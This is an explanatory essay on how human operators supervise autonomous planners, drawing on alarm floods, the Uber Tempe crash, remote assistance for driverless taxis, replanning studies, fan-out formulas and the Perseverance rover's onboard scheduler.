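Giving operators more of the machine's data does not necessarily help them. Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, distinguish three problems that people often confuse. The first is clutter, where there is too much on the screen and removing some of it should help. The second is a workload bottleneck, where there is more to analyse than time allows, so the person needs help from colleagues or software. The third and hardest is finding what is significant when nobody can tell in advance which data will matter.

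The significance of a sensor reading is hard to judge because it depends on context. A voltage reading of 36 means little while a drone is climbing, but it could mean a failing battery while the drone hovers in still air. A designer who hides the reading to reduce clutter may therefore hide it when it matters. Software that analyzes the readings reduces the workload, but an operator who has to check the software must still judge whether it relied on the right data.

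Woods and colleagues propose that "organisation precedes selectivity", meaning that people can pick out what matters only after the data is meaningfully arranged. They recommend displays that show the relationships, events and contrasts that are informative in a particular line of work. For the drone, that might be a chart of voltage against motor effort, on which a failing battery would stand out. They diagnose the problem and set requirements for solutions, but do not show that any particular display works.

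Control rooms provide some of the best evidence of this problem. In an alarm flood, one fault pushes many readings past their thresholds, and each sets off its own alarm. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, which left no time to consider what any of them meant.

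At both Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, operators had to find a wrong state estimate among many readings that were probably correct, so fewer alarms would not have solved everything. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled a relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut.

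A planner can reduce the information its operator has to process by combining many sensor readings into one estimate and one plan. However, this also removes details that might have shown her that something was wrong.

### Why more sensors can make a planner less predictable

Suppose engineers give the drone a third way to estimate its charge, with a typical error of 2 points. The typical error of the fused estimate falls from 1.8 to 1.3 points, so the drone will misjudge its battery less often. The weights are now 1/9 for the voltage and 4/9 for each of the other two estimates.

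When the current counter made up 80 per cent of the estimate, an operator could predict the drone fairly well by watching it. Now the counter makes up 44 per cent. If it shows 38 and the other two sources both show 42, the fused estimate is 40.2 and the drone correctly flies on. To predict the plan, the operator has to know all three readings and how to combine them. If the weights also vary with conditions, she has to track those too, and she is soon near the limit of four related variables that Halford and colleagues found.

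An extra sensor may make the drone easier to predict on ordinary days if it keeps the estimate far from the threshold most of the time. The drone is hard to predict mainly when the sensors disagree or the estimate is close to the threshold, which is also when an operator is most likely to have to step in.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software computed in the last few seconds before impact. The account below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system was still in development, and after the crash Uber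 changed several of the features involved.

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. To track and classify an object, the software combined data from all three kinds of sensor, giving some sensors priority over others and favouring the most recent observation. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, a record of where it had been, and a goal that depended on its label. An object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

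Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Two positions a second apart are enough to show that something is crossing a road, but a single position reveals no movement. The woman's label kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
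| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had therefore detected her for more than four seconds before the software predicted a collision. A consistent label might not have been enough to predict it sooner. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some of her tracking history, but the goal assigned with that label led it to predict that she would move along the next lane instead of across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

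At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. Three-tenths of a second later that was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking, which the system defined as an emergency. The software then held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

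After the delay, the car's response depended on whether braking within the system's limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. A slightly worse situation could therefore produce much gentler braking, which few people would expect from watching the road. In Tempe, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the car began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

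The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, got no alert when the one-second delay began. The first alert sounded as the car began to slow, 0.2 seconds before impact. While the car was moving, a tablet showed her the route and the car's movement, but NTSB's description of the display mentions no labels or predicted paths. Volvo, the car's maker, had built in a collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, suggested that the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

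The NTSB nevertheless named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she looked down six seconds before the impact and did not look up for about five. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also found that Uber had done too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The driver had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

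The crash is weak evidence that a better display would have saved the woman's life, since the driver was not looking at the road. It is better evidence that seeing the road is not always enough to predict what a machine will do. Uber expected its drivers to take over only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had mislabelled something. A driver who saw the woman in time would have had to judge whether the car was about to brake, and the tablet could not have shown that the software was predicting that the woman would not move.

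An earlier alert might have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late, while one at the first change of label would have left about two seconds to spare. But labels probably change often on an ordinary street, and an alert for each change would cause an alarm flood.

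### What remote staff for driverless cars see and decide

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to overrule it. Instead, companies employ remote assistants, who can help from an office when a car is unsure what to do. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the other six replied in letters that describe rather different powers:

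| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve the vehicle's proposals to go beyond its pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Motional | Approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
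| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or nudge the car a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, though a special team can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |

Waymo had never used its creeping tool outside training. Most of the companies stress that the driving software makes the final decision and can reject a suggestion from remote staff if it calculates that the suggestion is unsafe. Some remote staff do more than advise. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

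Some of these assistants get more of the driving system's information than Uber's safety driver did. According to Zoox's letter, its staff can see and hear what the driving system does, and can see the actions it intends to take. Motional's cars send staff a description of the situation and a proposed plan, and staff can also access the exterior cameras and sensors. None of the letters explains whether the screen shows the software's uncertainty.

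The assistants usually have little time to work out the situation for themselves. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They do not watch particular cars. According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when more context might help, and an available assistant replies within seconds on average. The assistant then returns to a pool to wait for another car. The software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

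The public does not know how often these replies change a car's plan. Senator Markey asked, but Waymo and May Mobility treated the figures as confidential, and Aurora answered only that the frequency varies. Markey's office (2026) criticised the companies for a lack of transparency and described safety practices as a patchwork.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and several human drivers also passed the bus illegally. These findings are preliminary and come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet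 explain the wrong answer.

The assistant in Austin supplied one fact for the state estimate, and the software chose the plan. This limits the value of the software's final say. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles its sensors detect, but it has more difficulty checking the answer to a question it sent because its own classification was uncertain. The engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The Austin incident supports him, because the car had stopped correctly before it received the assistant's answer.

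Remote staff can also receive more requests than they can answer promptly. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, which added to the congestion. As in an alarm flood, one cause had produced many separate requests. A comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law and policy, adds that some of the cars were blocking each other, and that clearing them may be difficult if remote assistants treat each car as independent. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.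 This reduces the load on its staff, but a car may now behave differently at the same dark signal depending on data that nobody at the junction can see.

Remote assistance has a more basic weakness when it depends on the car to request help. Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 because cars had driven into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: some cars had failed to recognise the zone, and some had put too much priority on avoiding other hazards. A person watching a car drive past the cones could not tell whether the error was in its state estimate or its choice of action. In either case, the car might not have been uncertain enough to request help.

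A later version of the recall report lists among the remedies greater remote-assistance capability for cars that have entered such a zone. The problem still recurred. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, after three of them drove into a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which makes that part of their behaviour easy to predict.

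## Frequent replanning and supervising several vehicles

An operator who has understood a plan can rely on that understanding only until the planner changes it. Replanning, which means changing a plan during execution because events or readings differ from what the planner expected, usually has one of four triggers:

- A timer. The planner looks for a better plan at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
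- A deviation. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, describe an underwater vehicle that compares its arrival time at each waypoint with the schedule. If it is late, it may replan its route, reschedule its tasks or change the priority of its goals. The planner on board the Perseverance rover also reschedules when activities finish early or late.
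- A failure. An action's precondition no longer holds, because of an outside event or because of something another machine did. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) gives military operations and warehouses as places where this happens.
- A new goal. Someone adds a task or withdraws one while the machine is already at work.

If the planner replans on a timer, the operator at least knows when the plan may change. To foresee a change caused by a deviation, she has to know the schedule, how far the machine has fallen behind it, and how much delay the planner tolerates. If a failure causes the change, she may get no warning.

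### Repairing a plan or starting again

Once something has triggered replanning, the planner can either plan afresh from the current state, ignoring the old plan, or repair the old plan by changing only the parts that no longer work. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two. They measured how far a new plan departs from the old one by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

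*D* = (actions only in the old plan) + (actions only in the new plan).

The lower this number is, the more stable the plan.

Suppose a drone has to photograph three sites, A, B and C, and return to base. The four places form a rectangle. Flying takes 3 minutes from A to B, 4 from B to C, 3 from C to base, and 5 along either diagonal. The drone has just photographed A when a helicopter closes the direct route between A and B. A detour from A to B through a waypoint X takes 9 minutes.

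| Plan | Remaining actions | Flying time | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Fly A to B, photograph B, fly B to C, photograph C, fly C to base | 10 minutes | – |
| Repaired | Fly A to X, fly X to B, photograph B, fly B to C, photograph C, fly C to base | 16 minutes | 3 |
| Fresh | Fly A to C, photograph C, fly C to B, photograph B, fly B to base | 14 minutes | 6 |

The repaired plan drops one flight and adds two. The fresh plan is two minutes shorter but replaces all three flights. To follow the repaired plan, an operator who remembers the old one has to learn only that the drone will go round by X. If the drone carries out the fresh plan without an explanation, she will see it turn away from the site she expected it to visit next.

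The measure does not take order into account, so the two photographs count as unchanged. A stricter measure counts actions as shared only if both plans contain them in the same order. The fresh plan then has eight differences, because the drone photographs the sites in reverse order, and the repaired plan still has three. The stricter count is probably closer to what an operator would notice.

Fox and colleagues found that their repair method produced more stable plans than planning from scratch, and could produce them more efficiently. This does not hold for every problem, since in the worst case repairing a plan is no easier than making a new one. They tested software, not people, so their results do not show that operators understand repaired plans better. That seems likely if the operator knew the old plan well, but the similarity between the plans does not help an operator who never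 read the old one.

Counting actions also treats all changes as equally important. If the flights change too, swapping the order of two photographs adds more to the count than dropping one, although the missing photograph matters more to the customer who ordered it. Stability measures only the difference between each plan and the one before it. If a planner makes five repairs with three differences each while the operator is busy, the current plan may differ in fifteen ways from the last one she read.

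### How often to show operators a new plan

A planner does not have to show the operator every plan it finds, so designers can choose how often to interrupt her. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this choice in a simulation where one person directs a team made up of several types of unmanned vehicle. The team searches an area for hidden targets, tracks them, and destroys the hostile ones.

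In the simulation that Cummings, How and colleagues describe in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, the operator approves a list of tasks instead of commanding individual vehicles, and the vehicles divide the list among themselves by bidding. Each vehicle bids the amount by which a task would improve the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. Vehicles can also swap tasks later without asking the operator. The software plans ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second, much faster than anyone could review the result. Human guidance still improved the team's performance by up to 50 per cent in the experiment. People helped by sending vehicles to places where they suspected undiscovered targets, but they did not significantly improve the tasks that needed fast and precise calculation.

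*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports the first experiment on prompting, in which software prompted operators to look at new plans every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could accept, reject or try to modify each plan, and could request a new one at any time. Rapid replanning raised their workload and worsened the performance of the whole system. Operators who tended to follow the prompts performed better, with less work, than those who ignored them and replanned at their own pace. The planner frustrated about 35 per cent of the participants.

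This result did not show whether people would choose a sensible rate themselves. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial that could set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each participant flew three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 and 120 seconds, in varying order. If participants left the dial alone, they could receive up to 30 prompts in the 30-second mission and up to seven in the 120-second mission. A prompt was a sound and a green button, and appeared only if the software had found a plan that it rated better than the current one. Between prompts, participants had to identify targets from images, approve weapon launches and answer messages.

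Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value influenced where they left it:

| Starting interval | Mean setting during the mission | Median setting | Mission performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 30 seconds | Fewest targets found, least time tracking them |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 45 seconds | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | 93 seconds | Better than 30 seconds at finding and tracking |

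Unlike in the earlier experiment, the starting interval made no significant difference to workload, measured either by how busy people were or by asking them. Clare and colleagues conclude that people used the dial to moderate their own workload. They lengthened the interval when prompts came quickly and shortened it when prompts came every two minutes, possibly because they were bored.

The worse results in missions that started at 30 seconds are harder to explain. On average, participants opened new plans about equally often in all three conditions, so they did not spend more time comparing schedules. The prompts themselves may have distracted them. The researchers counted participants as busy only while they were doing one of five tasks, such as identifying a target or comparing plans. Noticing a prompt and deciding to ignore it was not one of these tasks, so an operator could lose her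 train of thought repeatedly without appearing any busier. The experiment did not test whether the prompts were distracting, and the interval that participants set on the dial did not correlate with any measure of performance.

There may be no single best replanning rate. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning led the team to destroy more targets but track them less well. The right rate then depends on whether destroying or tracking targets matters more, which a planner cannot determine from the operator's workload.

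### How many vehicles one person can manage

Reviewing each new plan takes operator time, which limits how many vehicles one operator can supervise. The usual estimate of that limit, called fan-out, uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to understand the vehicle's problem, decide what to do and instruct it.

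Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a single robot. It works alone for NT minutes, needs the operator for IT minutes, and then works alone again, so it takes up this share of her time:

IT / (NT + IT).

If a robot works alone for 8 minutes and then needs her for 2, the share is 2/10, or 20 per cent. She can divide 100 per cent of her time among robots that each take 20 per cent, so she can manage five. In general,

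*fan-out* = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1,

which gives 8/2 + 1 = 5. The "+ 1" is the robot that she is dealing with while the others work alone.

In this calculation, a robot gets her attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that vehicles spend waiting, WT. A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. The formula becomes

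*fan-out* = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each vehicle in the example waits 2 minutes before she gets to it, the result is 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in a simulation where participants supervised four armed drones with fixed times for reaching their targets. Delaying one target usually changed a drone's arrival times at all the later ones. Including the time drones spent waiting for an operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent. Most of this waiting occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Automation that left operators only the exceptions to handle shortened the queue, but the prediction still fell by 36 per cent because people had to notice those exceptions.

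Replanning can also lower the limit given by the formula. If an operator has to review a new plan every 4 minutes instead of every 8, and each review still takes 2 minutes, she can manage three vehicles instead of five. The limit also drops to three if new plans come every 8 minutes but are so unfamiliar that she needs 4 minutes to review each. A more stable plan could therefore let her supervise more vehicles, if it is in fact quicker to review.

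### What the formula leaves out

In the first example, an operator with five vehicles would always be busy, so she could keep up only if their requests came exactly one after another. In practice, two vehicles will sometimes need her at once, and she will have no time to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four vehicles would keep her busy for 80 per cent of the time and three for 60 per cent, so this rule of thumb also suggests a limit of three.

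The version with waiting time has a different weakness, because it counts a vehicle's waiting as if it used up her attention. That makes sense if a waiting vehicle is in danger or is waiting because she has lost track of it. But with three vehicles that each now need her for 2 minutes in every 12, she is busy only half the time, and if waiting does no harm, she could handle up to six before running out of time. Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, since each additional one lengthens the queue, so designers cannot measure it with two vehicles and assume it will be the same with ten. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

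Both versions assume that the vehicles are alike and independent. Waymo has roughly 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. If all the cars were driving and each request took half a minute, the assistants could handle at most about one request per car every 21 minutes. That average doesn't predict the workload during an event like the San Francisco power cut, when many cars sent requests at once.

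Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Goodrich point out that someone who controls several robots has to remember the state and abilities of each, so the effort per robot grows with the number of robots. This effort is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer cannot easily tell whether a person is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how long a robot stays active and how many robots a person can keep going, and calculate the interaction effort from those. Neglect time can also mislead, since a designer could lengthen it by making a robot drive more slowly, which would raise the estimated fan-out while the robot got less done.

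Neglect time also depends on the operator, because a person who does not trust a robot will check on it sooner than necessary. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time the operator thinks it can. If a robot can work alone for 8 minutes but the operator checks it after 4, the simple formula gives 4/2 + 1 = 3 robots instead of 5. If the operator leaves a robot for 8 minutes when it can only manage 4, it will be stuck or working badly for the other 4. In the study, the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people managed, and Perkins and colleagues predict a larger shortfall when the operator's estimate is further from what the robot can do. An operator who can predict a plan well should estimate this time more accurately, so clearer plans may increase fan-out even if the robots do not improve.

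### Two agents in the laboratory and a hundred robots in the field

Some experiments suggest that even two machines are noticeably harder to supervise than one. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, asked 12 students to work with two kinds of software agent. One recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a task, and the student had to decide whether late information changed the recommendation. The other kept a ship on its path, and the student had to watch four readings and decide when to take over. The students handled one agent at a time or two at once, but completed the same number of tasks in every condition.

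| Agents | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Self-rated situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, same type | 38.6 | 24.7 |
| One at a time, different types | 41.0 | 25.3 |
| Two at once, same type | 46.8 | 18.2 |
| Two at once, different types | 49.8 | 15.1 |

Working with two agents at once raised students' workload, lowered their situation awareness and made them feel more out of the loop. Mixing the types of agent raised workload slightly, but it reduced situation awareness only when students had to watch both agents at once. Since the total work was the same, the extra load presumably came from dividing attention and switching between tasks. A system that presents requests one at a time, as Waymo's does, might avoid some of that load.

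The experiment had only twelve students, and Xu and colleagues did not report how accurately the students performed in it. The awareness scores came from a questionnaire, so they may partly reflect the higher workload. The experiment compared one agent with two, so it cannot show what would happen with twenty. If each additional agent added as much workload as the second one did, nobody could supervise a large group.

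Yet Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, and her colleagues have reported field exercises in which one person commanded a swarm of more than 100 ground and aerial robots. The exercises were part of OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and took place among buildings at military training sites. Commanders reported their workload every ten minutes. In the final exercise, in 2021, they also wore sensors, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate their workload. The estimate often rose above the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions.

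The two results conflict less than they seem to. The commanders used a virtual-reality display to choose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software decided which robots would carry it out and how, so the commanders did not have to supervise a hundred separate plans. By the simple formula, 100 robots that each need 2 minutes of individual attention in every 10 would occupy 20 operators, but one commander could manage the same robots as five groups of 20 if each group needed 2 minutes in every 10.

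Commanding robots as a group works only if the software can deal with most problems inside the group. If each robot has a problem it cannot solve alone every 8 minutes, a group of 20 will have one about every 24 seconds, and grouping does not help if all of these reach the commander. In a swarm, another robot can often take over from one with a flat battery, so nobody has to attend to that robot immediately. With driverless taxis, another working car does little to help a passenger in a stuck one. Group commands therefore suit searching an area better than carrying particular people or parcels.

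They also change what the operator can predict. The commander may know that a group will survey the east side of a building without knowing which robot will come round the corner. That is enough to direct the search, but not enough for a soldier standing at the corner.

The field exercises are strong evidence that one person can direct a large swarm in realistic conditions, but they do not show that swarm size had no effect on the commander's workload. The commanders were trained, and the exercises were not controlled comparisons like the one by Xu and colleagues. The workload estimates also depend on the model behind them. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes a newer method for estimating the part of workload that comes from speaking. It analyses five seconds of audio at a time and updates its estimate every second.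 The researchers trained it on values from software that models how demanding each task should be, so a good match with those values does not prove that the estimate matches what a particular person experiences. If such estimates prove reliable, a planner could use them to delay a prompt until the operator has time for it.

An operator who commands vehicles as a group still has to review their plans. Participants in the MIT experiments approved tasks and let the vehicles divide them up. Even so, their missions went worse when the prompts started at one every 30 seconds.

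## The Perseverance rover's onboard planner in daily use

Operators of the Mars rover Perseverance send it a list of activities with constraints, and since October 2023 an onboard planner has decided when to run each one. The planner revises the schedule several times a day without prompting the operators, who learn what it did only when the rover next sends data. Constraints, sensor readings and replanning all affect the schedule. Engineers at JPL have described the system in unusual detail, though almost everything known about it comes from people who built or run it.

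The planner settles when the rover drives but not where. Human drivers normally choose the route, apart from the two that Claude planned.

### From fixed times to permitted times

Until October 2023, Perseverance followed a master sequence, which starts each group of commands at a fixed time. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, set an example of one beside the plan file that replaced it:

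| | Old master sequence | New plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Remote science | Starts at 11:54:30, cleanup at 13:05:38 | Between 11:30 and 13:30, expected to take 53 minutes, needs a warm mast and camera |
| Drive | Starts at 13:12:34, cleanup at 15:10:21 | After remote science, needs warm wheel motors, not during a radio pass |
| Pictures after the drive | Start at 15:19:50, cleanup at 15:53:54 | After the drive, not at the same time as remote science |
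| Waking, heating, shutdown | 11:42:03, 11:50:42, 15:59:12 | The planner chooses the times |

A cleanup is a set of commands that stops anything still running from an activity.

Anyone who reads the old sequence can see that the rover will be driving at 14:00, but the plan file doesn't fix the drive's start time. If remote science starts at 11:30 and takes 53 minutes, the drive could begin at about 12:23, nearly 50 minutes earlier than in the old sequence, provided the wheel motors are warm by then. If remote science overruns, the drive starts later.

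Fixed times were wasteful because operators had to allow for slow days. The old sequence in the example leaves 71 minutes for remote science. On Curiosity, an earlier rover, activities took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). Under a master sequence, a rover that finishes early uses energy by staying awake until the next fixed time. The onboard planner can use that time or let the rover sleep, but the operators no longer have a timetable.

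### What an activity record contains

Each activity in the plan file is a record. If it has one time window and depends on one other activity, it has 23 entries:

| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Identity | Number, type (such as mandatory or optional), priority, and the command sequence that carries it out |
| Timing | Expected duration, earliest start, latest start, preferred start, and cutoff time |
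| Resources | Average power, maximum power, two data rates, shared equipment, and the number of sequence engines (software that runs command sequences) |
| Heating and sleep | The parts that must be warm, and how the activity affects waking |
| Radio | Whether it can run during a radio pass |
| Other activities | The activity it depends on, and the status that activity must have |
| Stopping | The cleanup sequence, how long it takes, and whether to switch off the activity's own commands if it is aborted |

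According to *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, operators can specify up to 100 activities in a plan. A full plan could therefore contain 2,300 values, many of which matter only in combination with another activity's values. To limit computing time, the planner considers only some of the activities at once and keeps the rest in a queue.

A single dependency setting can change which activities run. In one test that Parjan and Gaines describe, activity B depends on A, C depends on B, and D depends on C. B overruns, so C no longer fits before its cutoff and the planner drops it. The planner also drops D if D requires C to have "finished", but D runs if it requires C to have "finished or not been scheduled".

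Another rule is easier to misread. Suppose B requires that activity X has not been scheduled. If X does not exist in the current plan or the previous two, the software treats the requirement as unmet. Someone reading the requirement as ordinary English would expect it to be met, because X was never scheduled.

### How the planner builds a schedule

The planner is a greedy scheduler, like the one in the camera example. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, explains that this saves computing time on the rover's 133 MHz processor, which has about 90 software tasks to run. The planner puts each activity through two stages:

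1. It starts with the activity's permitted times and removes those that break another constraint, for example because the arm is busy or a required earlier activity has not finished.
2. Among the remaining times, it looks for one with enough energy and power for the activity, its heating and the time the rover must be awake.

If it finds no such time, it leaves the activity out.

Heating complicates the second stage. Motors and many instruments must be warm before use, so the planner adds a preheat before the activity and maintenance heating during it. A preheat takes longer and uses more energy in the cold morning than later in the day. Neighbouring activities can share a preheat if they use the same part of the rover. The energy an activity needs therefore depends on when it runs and which activities run next to it. Gaines calls thermal management by far the most complicated part of the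 planner.

The plan also depends on when the rover sleeps. The rover's generator supplies power all the time, but the computer uses more than that whenever it is awake, even when idle, so the battery recharges only during sleep. The planner therefore schedules naps, and both naps and waking periods have a minimum length. Placing a five-minute activity in the middle of a nap could use far more energy than the activity itself needs, because the rover would have to wake up and stay awake for the minimum time.

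### Starting early, starting late and rescheduling

A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. It runs about once a second and can change start times without waiting for a new schedule:

- Pull: if the rover is idle and a later activity already meets its conditions, the controller starts it early.
- Push: if an activity does not meet its conditions at the scheduled time, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller delays it.
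- Veto: if the delay becomes too long, the controller cancels that start, and the planner makes a new schedule.

The planner also makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or is aborted, and when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. While the rover is awake, it makes one every hour as well (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*).

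A scheduler run took six seconds on average in the first year, but can take tens of seconds. An activity due to start during a run could be late before the new schedule is ready. The scheduler therefore places nothing new in the next short stretch of time, called the commit window, and leaves the activities already due in it to the controller.

One temperature reading can affect the rest of the day through these rules. If an instrument is warmer than predicted, its preheat takes less time, so the controller starts the observation earlier. The rover then goes to sleep earlier and has more battery charge in the evening, which may allow an optional activity that the morning's schedule did not include. Operators can look up the rule behind each step, but to predict the result they would have to know the temperature before the rover measures it.

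### The operational record

Reich and Chien give figures up to 29 January 2025. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) extends them to September of that year, and a later talk with the same title (Chien, 2026) extends them to December.

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Martian days covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 | – |
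| Requested activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | Over 10 |

The planner has consistently averaged about 16 scheduling cycles per Martian day. As of early 2025, the quietest day had 5 cycles and the busiest had 55. Not every cycle surprises operators, because a new schedule may differ from the last one by only a few minutes. But on the busiest day, the planner made a new schedule more than twice an hour on average, even if the cycles were spread over the day and night.

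In the MIT simulation, operators could accept or reject each new plan. Perseverance's operators are too far away to do this. New schedules do not interrupt them, but they have to do all their checking before the day starts and work out afterward what happened.

### What surprised the operators

Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that experienced operators expected the planner to make smart choices about heating and time awake, and could be surprised by how "dumb" it was. Nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as the constraints allow, even if a later start would save energy. If an operator allows an activity to start any time from 8:00, the planner may therefore start it in the cold of the morning and use more energy, even if the activity could wait until noon.

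The team trained people to expect early starts. Hazelrig and colleagues think it would be even better to have software on the ground adjust the plan to save energy before the plan goes to the rover. Someone who knows the rule can probably predict a start "as early as allowed" more easily than the choices of a planner that weighed every possible start time.

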